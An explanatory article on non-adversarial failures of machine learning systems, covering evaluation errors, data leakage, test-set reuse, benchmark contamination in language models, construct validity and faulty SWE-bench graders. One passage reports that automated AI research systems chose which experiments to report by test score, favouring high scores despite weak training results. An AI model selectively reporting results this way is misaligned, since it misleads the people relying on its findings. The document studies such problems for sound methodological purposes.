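# Non-adversarial failures of machine learning systems: evaluation errors, misspecification and the reproduction of bias

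## What a failure without an attacker is

A *non-adversarial failure* is a harmful or wrong result of a machine learning system that nobody set out to cause. It is also commonly called an unintentional or accidental failure. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Spam filters, face recognition, credit scoring and chatbots all work this way. A spam filter fails non-adversarially when it sends a job offer to the junk folder because the offer resembles the junk it was trained on. If a spammer misspells "lottery" until the filter lets the message through, the failure is adversarial, because the spammer caused it on purpose.

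Most such failures start in the ordinary steps by which people build and test a model.

### Building a model and testing it

The most common kind of machine learning is *supervised learning*, learning from examples that come with the right answer. Suppose a clinic wants software to pick out patients who probably have a certain disease. The clinic starts with the records of past patients. Each record is an *example* and contains some measurements (age, blood pressure, lab results) and a *label*, here whether doctors eventually diagnosed the disease. The model is a formula that turns the measurements into a score between 0 and 1. It has adjustable numbers, a handful in a simple model and billions in a large neural network.

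At first the adjustable numbers are arbitrary and the scores are useless. To improve them, the builders need a *loss*, a formula that measures how bad a score is. A common choice is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives an ill patient a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, but a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. *Training* means repeatedly adjusting the numbers by small amounts in the direction that lowers the average loss across the examples. Nothing in this procedure checks the labels, so a wrong label affects the numbers as much as a right one.

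A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise them. Builders therefore set some records aside before training and score the finished model on those, which is called a *held-out test*. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is this split between training and test data. Since the late 1980s, researchers have also shared datasets that are already split, so that different teams can rank their models on the same test, called a *benchmark*. Large language models fit this scheme too. The label in the first stage of their training is the next word of a text, and the benchmark is often a list of exam questions.

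If the score is good enough, the clinic starts using the model on new patients, which is called *deployment*. The test score now serves as a forecast, which assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. (Statisticians would say that both are drawn from the same distribution.) Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, warn that real use often violates this assumption. The clinic may lend the model to a town with older patients, or the lab may buy a new machine that reads slightly high. The old test score does not reflect such changes. The forecast also assumes that the test records played no part in development. If they did, which is called *data leakage*, the score comes out too high.

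### What the scores mean

Say the clinic's held-out test contains 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The model flags everyone whose score is above some threshold.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the standard measures come out of these four inner counts.

- The *base rate* is the share of cases that are truly positive: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
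- *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model gets right: 890 out of 1,000, or 89%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy people it flags: 90 out of 900, or 10%.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of ill people it misses: 20 out of 100, or 20%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are really ill: 80 out of 170, or 47%.

The model classifies 89% of people correctly, but more than half of those it flags are healthy. Accuracy is the least informative of these numbers. A program that flagged nobody would score 90%, higher than the model, without finding a single ill patient. Google advises developers to avoid accuracy as a metric when one class is much rarer than the other.

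Precision can also mislead, because it changes with the base rate. If the same model, with the same two error rates, screens 10,000 members of the general public, of whom 1% are ill, it still catches 80 of the 100 ill people but now flags 990 healthy ones. Precision drops from 47% to about 7%, while accuracy rises slightly to 89.9%.

Apart from the base rate, all of these figures depend on where the clinic puts the threshold. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. The *AUC* (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. Google's *Classification*, a lesson for developers, defines it as the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. The clinic's test has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score.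 Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC reduces performance to a single number, two models with the same AUC can behave quite differently in use. At a false positive rate of 10%, one might catch 80% of the ill patients and the other only 50%.

### How far luck can move a score

A test is a sample, and another batch of patients from the same clinic would have given a slightly different score. If a model's true accuracy is p, each test item is like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "right" with probability p. One toss has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the *standard error*:

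SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a model that gets 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the margin is about 3.5 points either way. The true figure could easily be 77% or 83%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving the margin takes four times as many items.

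A difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone, because it carries the error of both. If two models both score near 80%, each tested on a different set of 500 items, a gap of less than about 5 points could be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the chance error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the margin shrinks to 3.5 points. Miller also warns about questions that come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points once he allowed for the grouping. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, most researchers still publish scores without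 error bars, and a 2-point gap between models on a few thousand items is often noise.

The margin of error is widest where there are fewest cases. In the clinic's table, the false negative rate is based on only the 100 ill patients out of 1,000, so the measured 20% is compatible with anything from 12% to 28%. If only 20 of the ill patients belong to some minority, a measured rate of 20% for that minority is uncertain by 17 or 18 points either way (and the formula is rough for so few cases). A test can therefore give a fairly precise estimate of a model's overall accuracy but a very imprecise one for a small group.

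All of this accounts only for random sampling error. A million test records from the wrong town would give a tiny standard error, but the estimate would still be wrong.

### Adversaries, and their absence

Computer security starts from an opponent. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *adversary* as a person, group, organisation or government that "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". A *threat model* states what needs protecting, from whom, and what the adversary can know and do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the description of the adversary into goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the spam filter, the adversary's goal might be to get an advertisement into an inbox. The spammer may know only which test messages got through, and can reword the message but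 cannot change the filter.

What a test must measure depends on whether there is an adversary. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, and that may be fine for ordinary users, who will hardly ever encounter one either. An adversary searches for the bad input and then sends it repeatedly. An ordinary test estimates the average loss E[L(f(x), y)], where L is the loss, f is the model, x is a case and y is its right answer. A security test needs an estimate of E[max L(f(x′), y)], where the maximum is over every altered version x′ that the adversary could make of x. A few hundred or a few thousand random cases are often enough to estimate the average, but the maximum is usually impossible to compute exactly.

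That makes non-adversarial failures easier to measure than adversarial ones, as long as the test cases resemble the cases in use and the score measures what matters.

Writers on risk define these failures slightly differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) reserves "threat" for security and uses "hazard" for any condition that can lead to harm, so a model that misses ill patients is a hazard even when no threat is involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a category of "malfunctions", separate from malicious use, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) prefers "accidents". *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, classifies failures by whether an active adversary caused them. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, instead calls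 a risk unintentional when it is an *unexpected* outcome of pursuing a goal.

Expecting a harm is different from seeking it, though. A bank knows that its fraud detector will freeze some honest customers' cards, but it does not want this to happen, so the frozen cards are a non-adversarial failure under the definition at the start of this section.

Of the 1,480 risks in their database that Slattery and colleagues could sort by cause, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and the rest were unclear. These figures come from published lists of risks, so they measure what the compilers of those lists worry about, not how often either kind of harm happens.

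### What a failure can damage

*Efficacy* is whether a system does its task, *safety* is whether it avoids causing harm, and *fairness* is whether its errors and benefits fall evenly across groups of people. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) includes all three, in slightly different words, in its longer list of characteristics of trustworthy AI.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that safety is more than a stricter standard of efficacy. A model can be reliable or unreliable on its own, but safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines around it. The clinic's model misses one ill patient in five. If a doctor sees everyone anyway and the model only sets the order of the queue, a missed patient waits an extra hour. If the clinic sends unflagged people home, a missed patient can die. A model's efficacy also doesn't establish that it is fair.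 The overall false negative rate of 20% could consist of 8 misses among 80 ill patients from one group (10%) and 12 among 20 from another (60%).

"Bias" has two senses. In statistics, it means a systematic error that makes estimates too high or too low on average. In the social sense, it means unfair differences between groups, whether a system treats some people worse or works less well for them. A bathroom scale that reads one kilogram heavy for everybody has only the first kind of bias. Conversely, a model could predict a prejudiced manager's decisions without statistical bias and still reproduce the prejudice. From here on, "bias" has the social sense unless it is called "statistical".

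### Three families of failure

*Evaluation errors* are faults in a test that make its results a poor guide to how the system will perform in use. A company might test its customer service chatbot only on neatly typed questions in the standard language and find that it does well. Tan and colleagues would include misspellings, varied grammar and dialects in such a test, because that is how customers write. Without them, the company learns about the failure from its users. The failure is also unfair, because it affects speakers of the dialects that the test left out. Tan and colleagues point out that where chatbots replace staff in an essential service, the people who most need welfare may speak only a colloquial variety of the language. If a pharmacy uses the chatbot to answer questions about doses, a misunderstanding is dangerous.

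*Misspecification* means that the model or its objective does not fit the task. For example, an essay-marking program might take in only word counts, sentence lengths and spelling mistakes. Whether an argument holds together depends on the order of the sentences, so no formula built on those counts can measure it, however many essays the builders collect. The objective may also be wrong. The builders want to reward good writing, but they train the program to predict the marks that hurried teachers gave. Long, empty essays then do well, and a pupil who argues soundly in a second language, in short plain sentences, does badly. Tan and colleagues observe that inaccurate scoring matters little for feedback on ungraded homework but a great deal in a national exam that decides university admission.

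The third family is *reproduced bias*, in which a model learns an unfair pattern from its data and repeats it. For example, a firm might train a model to sort job applications, using its own past decisions as labels. If its managers used to reject women who were as qualified as the men they hired, a model that predicts the labels well will reject equally qualified women too. Removing the applicant's sex from the data may not help, because a women's college or a career break can indicate it. The firm also loses good candidates, so the bias harms efficacy as well as fairness. In medicine, the same mechanism can leave ill people without treatment, which makes it a safety problem.

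These failures can compound, and a faulty test does the most damage because builders rely on the test to notice the other two failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" even for the most capable general-purpose systems. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky these systems will be in the real world.

Biased records can hide a model's failures, as the clinic example shows. Suppose the clinic's doctors have long overlooked the disease in one ethnic group, so that the records mark only 10 of the group's 20 ill members in the test set as ill. Model A reproduces the doctors' error and flags exactly those 10. Its false negative rate for the group is zero when scored against the records, but the true rate is 50%. Model B correctly flags all 20, but 10 of those count as false positives when scored against the records. A team that chooses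 by test score will pick model A. Collecting more records from the same doctors would only make the team more confident in that choice.

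## Tests contaminated by training data or repeated use

The clinic's held-out test fairly predicts the model's performance only while it stays independent of the model. This is hard to maintain because the builders usually have all the records on one computer and can see the test patients' data while making dozens of small decisions. Even choosing between models by their test scores is a form of data leakage. People rarely look for leakage because its only visible sign is a good result.

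Some kinds of leak raise the score more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared several kinds on 2,047 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and medians of about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. The experiments used *cross-validation*, which splits the data into five parts (*folds*), trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing once. For each dataset, Roth ran a correct version of the experiment and a version with one deliberate leak, using the same folds, and recorded how much the leak raised the AUC. A gain of 0.04 would raise a model's AUC from, say, 0.78 to 0.82, which could be enough to meet a hospital's threshold for adopting it.

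### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

Before training, builders commonly rescale each measurement by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a clinic computes the mean blood pressure over all its records, including those of test patients, the rescaled training data will contain some information about the test set.

Roth found that rescaling with all the data, including the test set, has almost no effect on the AUC, although textbooks warn against it. It added 0.000 on average, and similar steps added at most 0.001. A chain of three such leaks lowered the AUC by 0.007. One test patient barely changes the mean used for rescaling, and that mean contains no information about who is ill.

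Steps that use the labels can inflate test scores if they are run before the data are split. *Target encoding* replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the share of patients in it who are ill. When Roth computed those shares on all the data, the AUC rose by 0.021. Picking the most predictive columns before splitting the data raised the AUC by only 0.001 on ordinary tables, but by 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, and by up to 0.10 on some of them. Genetic data often have that shape, with thousands of genes and a few hundred patients.

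### Choosing models by test score

Suppose the builders train 20 models and report the one that scores best on the test. Suppose also that all 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and that the test has 1,000 cases. Each score is then 80% plus some luck, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points. The best of k scores stays below some value x only if all k of them do. If the errors are independent,

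P(best ≤ x) = F(x)^k

where F(x) is the chance that a single score is at most x. Scores from a test this large follow a bell curve closely, and for a bell curve the average of the best of 20 lies 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The expected winning score is therefore 80 + 1.87 × 1.26, or about 82.4%. On new patients, the winner drops back to 80%.

When a test is small and has many competitors, the top score can be high by chance alone. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting 18 or more right. Among 1,000 independent entrants, the chance that at least one does so is 18%.

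Real models are less independent than that. Because they tend to miss the same cases, they share much of their luck, and nobody can gain by selecting on luck that every candidate has. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected winning score is

p + SE × √(1 − ρ) × m

where m is the number of standard errors for that many independent tries (1.87 for 20). For the example above, this gives:

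| Models tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| 20 | 82.4% | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 82.2% | 81.0% |

All this assumes that the builders fix their candidate models in advance. More often they look at a score, change something and test again, so each new model depends on the last score. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error from k fixed candidates on n test cases grows at most on the order of √(log k / n), while even a simple adaptive strategy can produce a bias on the order of √(k / n). For the same n, raising k from 20 to 400 multiplies the first quantity by about 1.4 and the second by about 4.5.

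Roth tested selection by picking the best of ten model configurations by test score. Its AUC was on average 0.040 higher than that of a configuration picked at random, and it was higher in 92% of the datasets. The 0.040 overstates the harm, because a model that wins on the test often really is better. To estimate how much of the gain was luck, Roth compared runs of the same method that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that starts a program's random choices. Such runs should be about equally good, so any gain from picking the best seed is presumably luck. On that assumption, luck accounted for about 90% of the 0.040 on datasets of typical size, but only about 10% on datasets of 10,000 rows.

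The seed figures are less reliable. Picking the best of ten seeds added 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 in another. In a third, the gain was 0.059 at 2,000 rows and 0.007 at 5,000. If the gain were due to luck that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it should have fallen only to about 0.037. The set of datasets also changed between the two sizes, so Roth's conclusion that seed-picking stops mattering by 5,000 rows needs to be checked on a fixed set of datasets.

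Selection also affects public *leaderboards*, which rank models by their score on a shared benchmark. A company can test many variants privately and submit only the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, mention that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 language model before one release. They calculate that allowing for selection among 27 related variants requires the same extra margin as for 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants are. Accounting for this similarity makes no difference to most of the rankings they checked. Of 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beats the one ranked just below it, 391 were too close to call even with no hidden selection.

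On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, the selection effect can be larger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a simulation in which testing ten private variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's share of the votes against an equal opponent from 50% to about 64%.

The same problem can occur when software does the research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that run experiments and write papers without human help. Neither system trained on the test data, but both used test scores to decide which experiments to report, favouring those with high scores even when the training or validation results were weak.

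### Duplicates on both sides of the split

A patient who registered twice may end up in both the training set and the test set. The model can then get the test case right because it memorized the training record. Builders sometimes create such duplicates themselves when ill patients are rare, by copying those patients' records to balance the data (*oversampling*). If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same record can end up in both sets.

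How much this contamination inflates a model's score depends on how well the model can memorise. Roth put copies of test rows into the training data at rates of 5%, 10% and 30%. Decision trees, which can keep splitting the data until every training case has its own branch, gained most, while simple formulas with few adjustable numbers, such as logistic regression, gained little. At the 10% rate, the more flexible methods gained between 0.013 and 0.026 in AUC, and in the most extreme setting the gain passed 0.07. Oversampling before the split was worse on small datasets, adding 0.247 at 50 rows and 0.069 at 2,000. SMOTE, a popular refinement that creates in-between cases instead of copying real ones, leaked just as much.

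### Random splits of data that arrive in order or in groups

Shuffling records before splitting them into training and test sets is often the fairest method, but it causes a problem when a clinic will use its model on future patients. If the records run from 2015 to 2024, a random split trains the model on some patients from 2024 and tests it on others from 2016, whereas in use the model will have no data from the future. A similar problem arises when several records come from the same patient. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that tried to predict gene mutations from images of tissue. Images of the same patient were in both the training and the test set, although the claim was about new patients.

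In both cases the test measures performance on an easier task than the real one. A difference between the test data and the data in use is called *distribution shift*. Cross-validation with random folds can't reveal the error because shuffling removes the structure that would show it.

Roth's evidence here is limited. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, random splits gave an AUC 0.023 higher than splits that respected time, but the difference was positive in only 57% of them. For credit card fraud, the difference was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 on the full data. A single dataset with groups showed a gain of 0.01. How much a random split distorts the score seems to depend on how fast the conditions that produce the data change, which is hard to test with a benchmark collection made up mostly of tables without dates.

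### Error bars, and how far to trust the numbers

Cross-validation also makes results look more precise than they are. The half-width of the usual 95% interval is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the five fold scores, divided by √5. Dividing by √5 assumes that the scores are independent, but any two of the five models share three quarters of their training data. Roth set aside half of each dataset to get a reference AUC and found that the interval contained it only 55% of the time, with about the same figure for small and large datasets. Leaving out the division by √5 raised this to 87%. The reference AUC is itself an estimate, and its error accounts for some of the shortfall, so the interval's true coverage is probably a little higher than 55%.

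Roth conducted the study alone and also develops software designed to block these mistakes. The raw results are not yet public. The study covers only yes-or-no predictions from tables, mainly with six standard methods, none of them neural networks. Roth split the datasets into two halves beforehand, and the main effects were nearly the same in both. That makes the ranking of the leaks fairly convincing for data of this kind, but the study provides no evidence about images or text.

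### How often leakage happens

Kapoor and Narayanan counted errors that researchers had made by accident, unlike the deliberate error that Roth measured. They gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together identified 294 papers with leakage. A later version of the list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review of 171 papers that predict court decisions and other legal outcomes, 156 had leakage.

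These totals are a lower bound on the number of affected papers, and they can't give a rate for science as a whole, because they come from fields where someone had looked for the problem. The count of 648 papers also doesn't measure how large the error in each one was.

Kapoor and Narayanan measured how leakage affected results in one subject, civil war prediction, using 12 papers that shared their full code and data. Four of the papers claimed that complex machine learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old method, and those were the only four with leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage almost disappeared. In one paper, the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

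In one of the four papers, the leak came from filling in missing values in the training and test data together. Roth found this kind of preprocessing leak harmless, but the experiments covered rescaling, encoding and several other steps, not filling in missing values. That step can do real harm if the procedure uses the outcome column, because the filled-in values then contain information about the outcome. Roth's average over 2,047 tidy benchmark tables is therefore weak evidence that the step is safe when many values are missing.

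The survey also includes a type of leak that no method of splitting the data can catch. Spotting it requires knowing what the columns mean. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it.

### ImageNet and the suspicion of overuse

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores had become meaningless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs. They collected 10,000 new photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave labellers the same instructions. Every model was 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, with the best one falling from 83% to 72%.

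Roth cites this drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the scores, but Recht and colleagues concluded the opposite. If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have dropped the most, because they had been tuned the most. They dropped slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new photos, so they attributed the drop to small differences in difficulty.

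Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the team had matched the difficulty of the two sets. After they corrected for it, 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The limited role of reuse fits the table above. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that ImageNet models share far more mistakes than independent models would, which leaves less room for one model to outscore the others by luck.

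### Contamination in language models

Large language models learn from text collected across the web, where many benchmarks are published, often with answers. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It resembles the duplicate problem, except that outsiders usually cannot see the training data, and sometimes even the developers know only roughly what it contains.

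To measure the effects of contamination, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text to which they had deliberately added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained with ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those trained with none, but at around 100 copies the scores rose to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorized solutions without learning to solve the problems.

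*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found a different result with larger models. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model without that fact could only guess. Singh then gave two copies of each model extra training, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies task by task. Exposure to the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a base of about 25%. Rewording the tasks preserved nearly all of the gain, and restructuring them preserved 2.8 to 5.6 points.

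The two findings are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had memorised strings of text that a changed problem no longer matched, while Singh's models had learned a fact that remained useful however the task was worded. Real contamination can take either form, so a model that passes a reworded test may still be contaminated. Neither experiment shows how to correct a published score, because the MATH models were tiny by current standards, with at most 344 million parameters, and Singh's tasks were designed to leave nothing to work out by reasoning.

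### Detecting contamination

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. This requires access to the data, and a search for matching strings misses paraphrases and translations. Without access, an investigator can test for *verbatim recall* by giving the model the first half of a test question and checking whether it continues word for word. A match is strong evidence that the model has seen the text, though it might have answered correctly anyway. If the model can't continue the question, the test may still be contaminated, because a model can benefit from a leaked fact without being able to quote its source.

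Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to a benchmark's text. Models tend to assign higher probability, and so have lower loss, on text they were trained on than on new text, so an unusually low loss suggests contamination. Even a single copy of MATH in the training data markedly lowered the loss on the test text for almost all of Schaeffer and colleagues' models, though their scores hadn't changed. Such methods may therefore detect contamination that has made no practical difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that these detectors also get worse when the leaked text has been paraphrased.

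A third approach compares scores on old questions with scores on questions written after the model's training data was collected. A model that scores much higher on the old questions may have memorised them, or the new questions may be harder. The ImageNet episode shows that this difference in difficulty can easily arise even when researchers carefully try to avoid it. The comparison also cannot detect a leak that raises scores on old and new questions alike.

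Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, put three of the more sophisticated statistical detectors through 335 trials on 25 models, and counted 201 correct results, or 60%. A coin would manage about half. Each method failed in its own way:

- *LLM Dataset Inference* compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen. It worked well when the two sets were truly alike. When they differed in style or difficulty, it mistook the difference for a sign of training, and accused a model called OLMo 2 of training on two benchmarks that it had never trained on.
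- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* generates an artificial comparison set, which takes far more text than a benchmark contains. With about 2,000 samples per dataset it got 12 of 32 cases right, and with nearly the full data 23.
- *CoDeC* shows the model a few other questions from the same benchmark first. This usually helps with unfamiliar material and does little for material the model already knows. CoDeC could tell broad sources apart, but it gave nearly the same score to the part of a dataset that a model had trained on and the part it hadn't.

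Contamination is even harder to detect in newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers don't publish the chains of steps they train these models on. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), later reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) hides the traces of earlier contamination, and contaminating an advanced reasoning model with worked-out chains leaves hardly any evidence. A clean result from today's detectors is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Zarzecki and colleagues think it would be better to rely on developers disclosing what they trained on.

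### Remedies and what they cost

*Nested validation* deals with selection by choosing the model in an inner round of cross-validation and scoring that choice in an outer round, on data the inner round did not use. It takes more computing time. Comparing 20 configurations with ordinary five-fold cross-validation takes 100 training runs, and the nested version takes 505. This is practical for a small table but impractical for a large language model, so developers of large models use a separate *validation set* for choosing and a test set that they use only once. Holding out both sets leaves fewer cases for training, or produces wider error bars if the sets are kept small.

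Preventing leaks through time or groups requires a split that mimics real use, such as training on earlier data and testing on later data, or keeping all of each patient's records together in either the training set or the test set. The scores will usually be lower and less certain. A thousand scans from 50 patients are closer to 50 independent cases than to a thousand, and a model tested on early years has had little history to learn from. Developers also have to know which records belong together, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that they often don't.

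Checking for all these problems by hand is tedious, and automatic checks so far work best on preprocessing leakage, the least harmful kind. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that checks research code for methodological errors. On a set of human-labelled notebooks, the program found every case of preprocessing leakage, though about a third of its alarms were false. It found only 18% of the cases in which researchers had used a test repeatedly, and none of the duplicates across the split. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions in which researchers argue that their results are free of leakage. Filling it in may take an afternoon, but a reader can't verify the answers without the code and data. Similarly, when Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor check papers by automated research systems for methodological flaws, its accuracy was 51% with the paper alone and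 74% when it also had the logs and code.

A *private test*, which an independent organiser keeps secret, prevents contamination as long as it stays secret. But outsiders can't check its questions for mistakes, and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found many mistakes in public tests. Repeated use is still a problem, because every published score reveals a little about the test. Møllersen and Holsbø mention a partial remedy for contests, an algorithm that updates an entrant's public score only after a significant improvement, but this gives entrants less feedback.

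Another way to limit contamination is to keep replacing the questions, as the language model benchmarks LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do. This requires people to write and check new questions indefinitely, and scores from different months are hard to compare if the difficulty has changed. A question is also uncontaminated only for models whose training data predates it, so each new generation of models needs a new edition of the test.

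## Tests that measure or score the wrong thing

A test can mislead even if no model has ever seen its questions. Suppose a school judges its pupils' French by a spelling test. Even if nobody cheats and the marks are repeatable, a pupil can get full marks without being able to order a coffee in French. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. "Reasoning" in a language model can't be observed directly either, so benchmark makers have to pick something observable to stand for it.

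### From a concept to a claim

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a concept, a task that stands for the concept, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. One of their examples is GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. The concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. The claim is that a model with a high score can reason.

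Testing can go wrong at every step, from the model's answer to the interpretation of its score. A model may reason soundly but fail a word problem because it misreads the story or makes an arithmetic mistake. Exact matching marks "a dozen" wrong if the answer key has "12". People may also conclude more than the test supports, for example by treating a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring school maths, which is a much narrower ability.

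To see how common such weaknesses are, the researchers searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. A language model helped discard irrelevant papers. Then 29 experts read the remaining 445 benchmark papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

About 78% of the papers defined the concept to be measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical case. Two teams that disagree about what counts as harm can build careful tests that rank the same models in opposite orders.

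Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from easily available datasets (a *convenience sample*), and another 27% took some of their items this way. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a maths exam. Because pupils sit it without a calculator, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score does not predict how well it will handle large, awkward numbers.

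Some tasks also require a skill that the benchmark isn't meant to measure. About 21% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for exchanging data, so a model can lose the mark for a correct answer by misplacing a bracket.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. These percentages are rough, since two experts who independently reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some of the most influential ones.

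### Why running more tests may not help

Users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on one set of problems. In a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) considers the obvious approach of averaging scores across many maths benchmarks, on the reasoning that each has its own faults and these should cancel out.

This works only if the faults are unrelated and the benchmarks have mathematics in common. Psychologists check the second condition by testing whether scores on two maths tests correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a vocabulary test. But among language models nearly all scores rise together, because larger models do better at almost everything, so two maths benchmarks can correlate closely without either being a good test of maths. Kearns found that when researchers apply the standard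 methods from psychology to benchmark scores, the "ability" they extract is often little more than a stand-in for the model's size.

Kearns addressed the problem by including model size in the calculation as a cause of the abilities and allowing for measurement error in each score. The resulting estimates were better than an earlier method's at predicting scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting.

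### Graders that reject correct work

Programming benchmarks seem safer, since running the model's code can show whether it works. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a real problem reported in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, then edits the code. The edit counts as a solution if it passes a set of hidden tests, which are short programs. The project's developers wrote most of them to check their own fix.

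In 2024 OpenAI had engineers weed out faulty tasks, which left a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. A second audit, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the 500 that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and rejected solutions that worked.
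- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

In one task with overly strict tests, the model has to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, produce diagrams that show the types programmers have written into their code. The developer who originally fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests load that function by name, but the task description doesn't mention it. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file crashes while loading and the model fails, even if its diagrams are correct.

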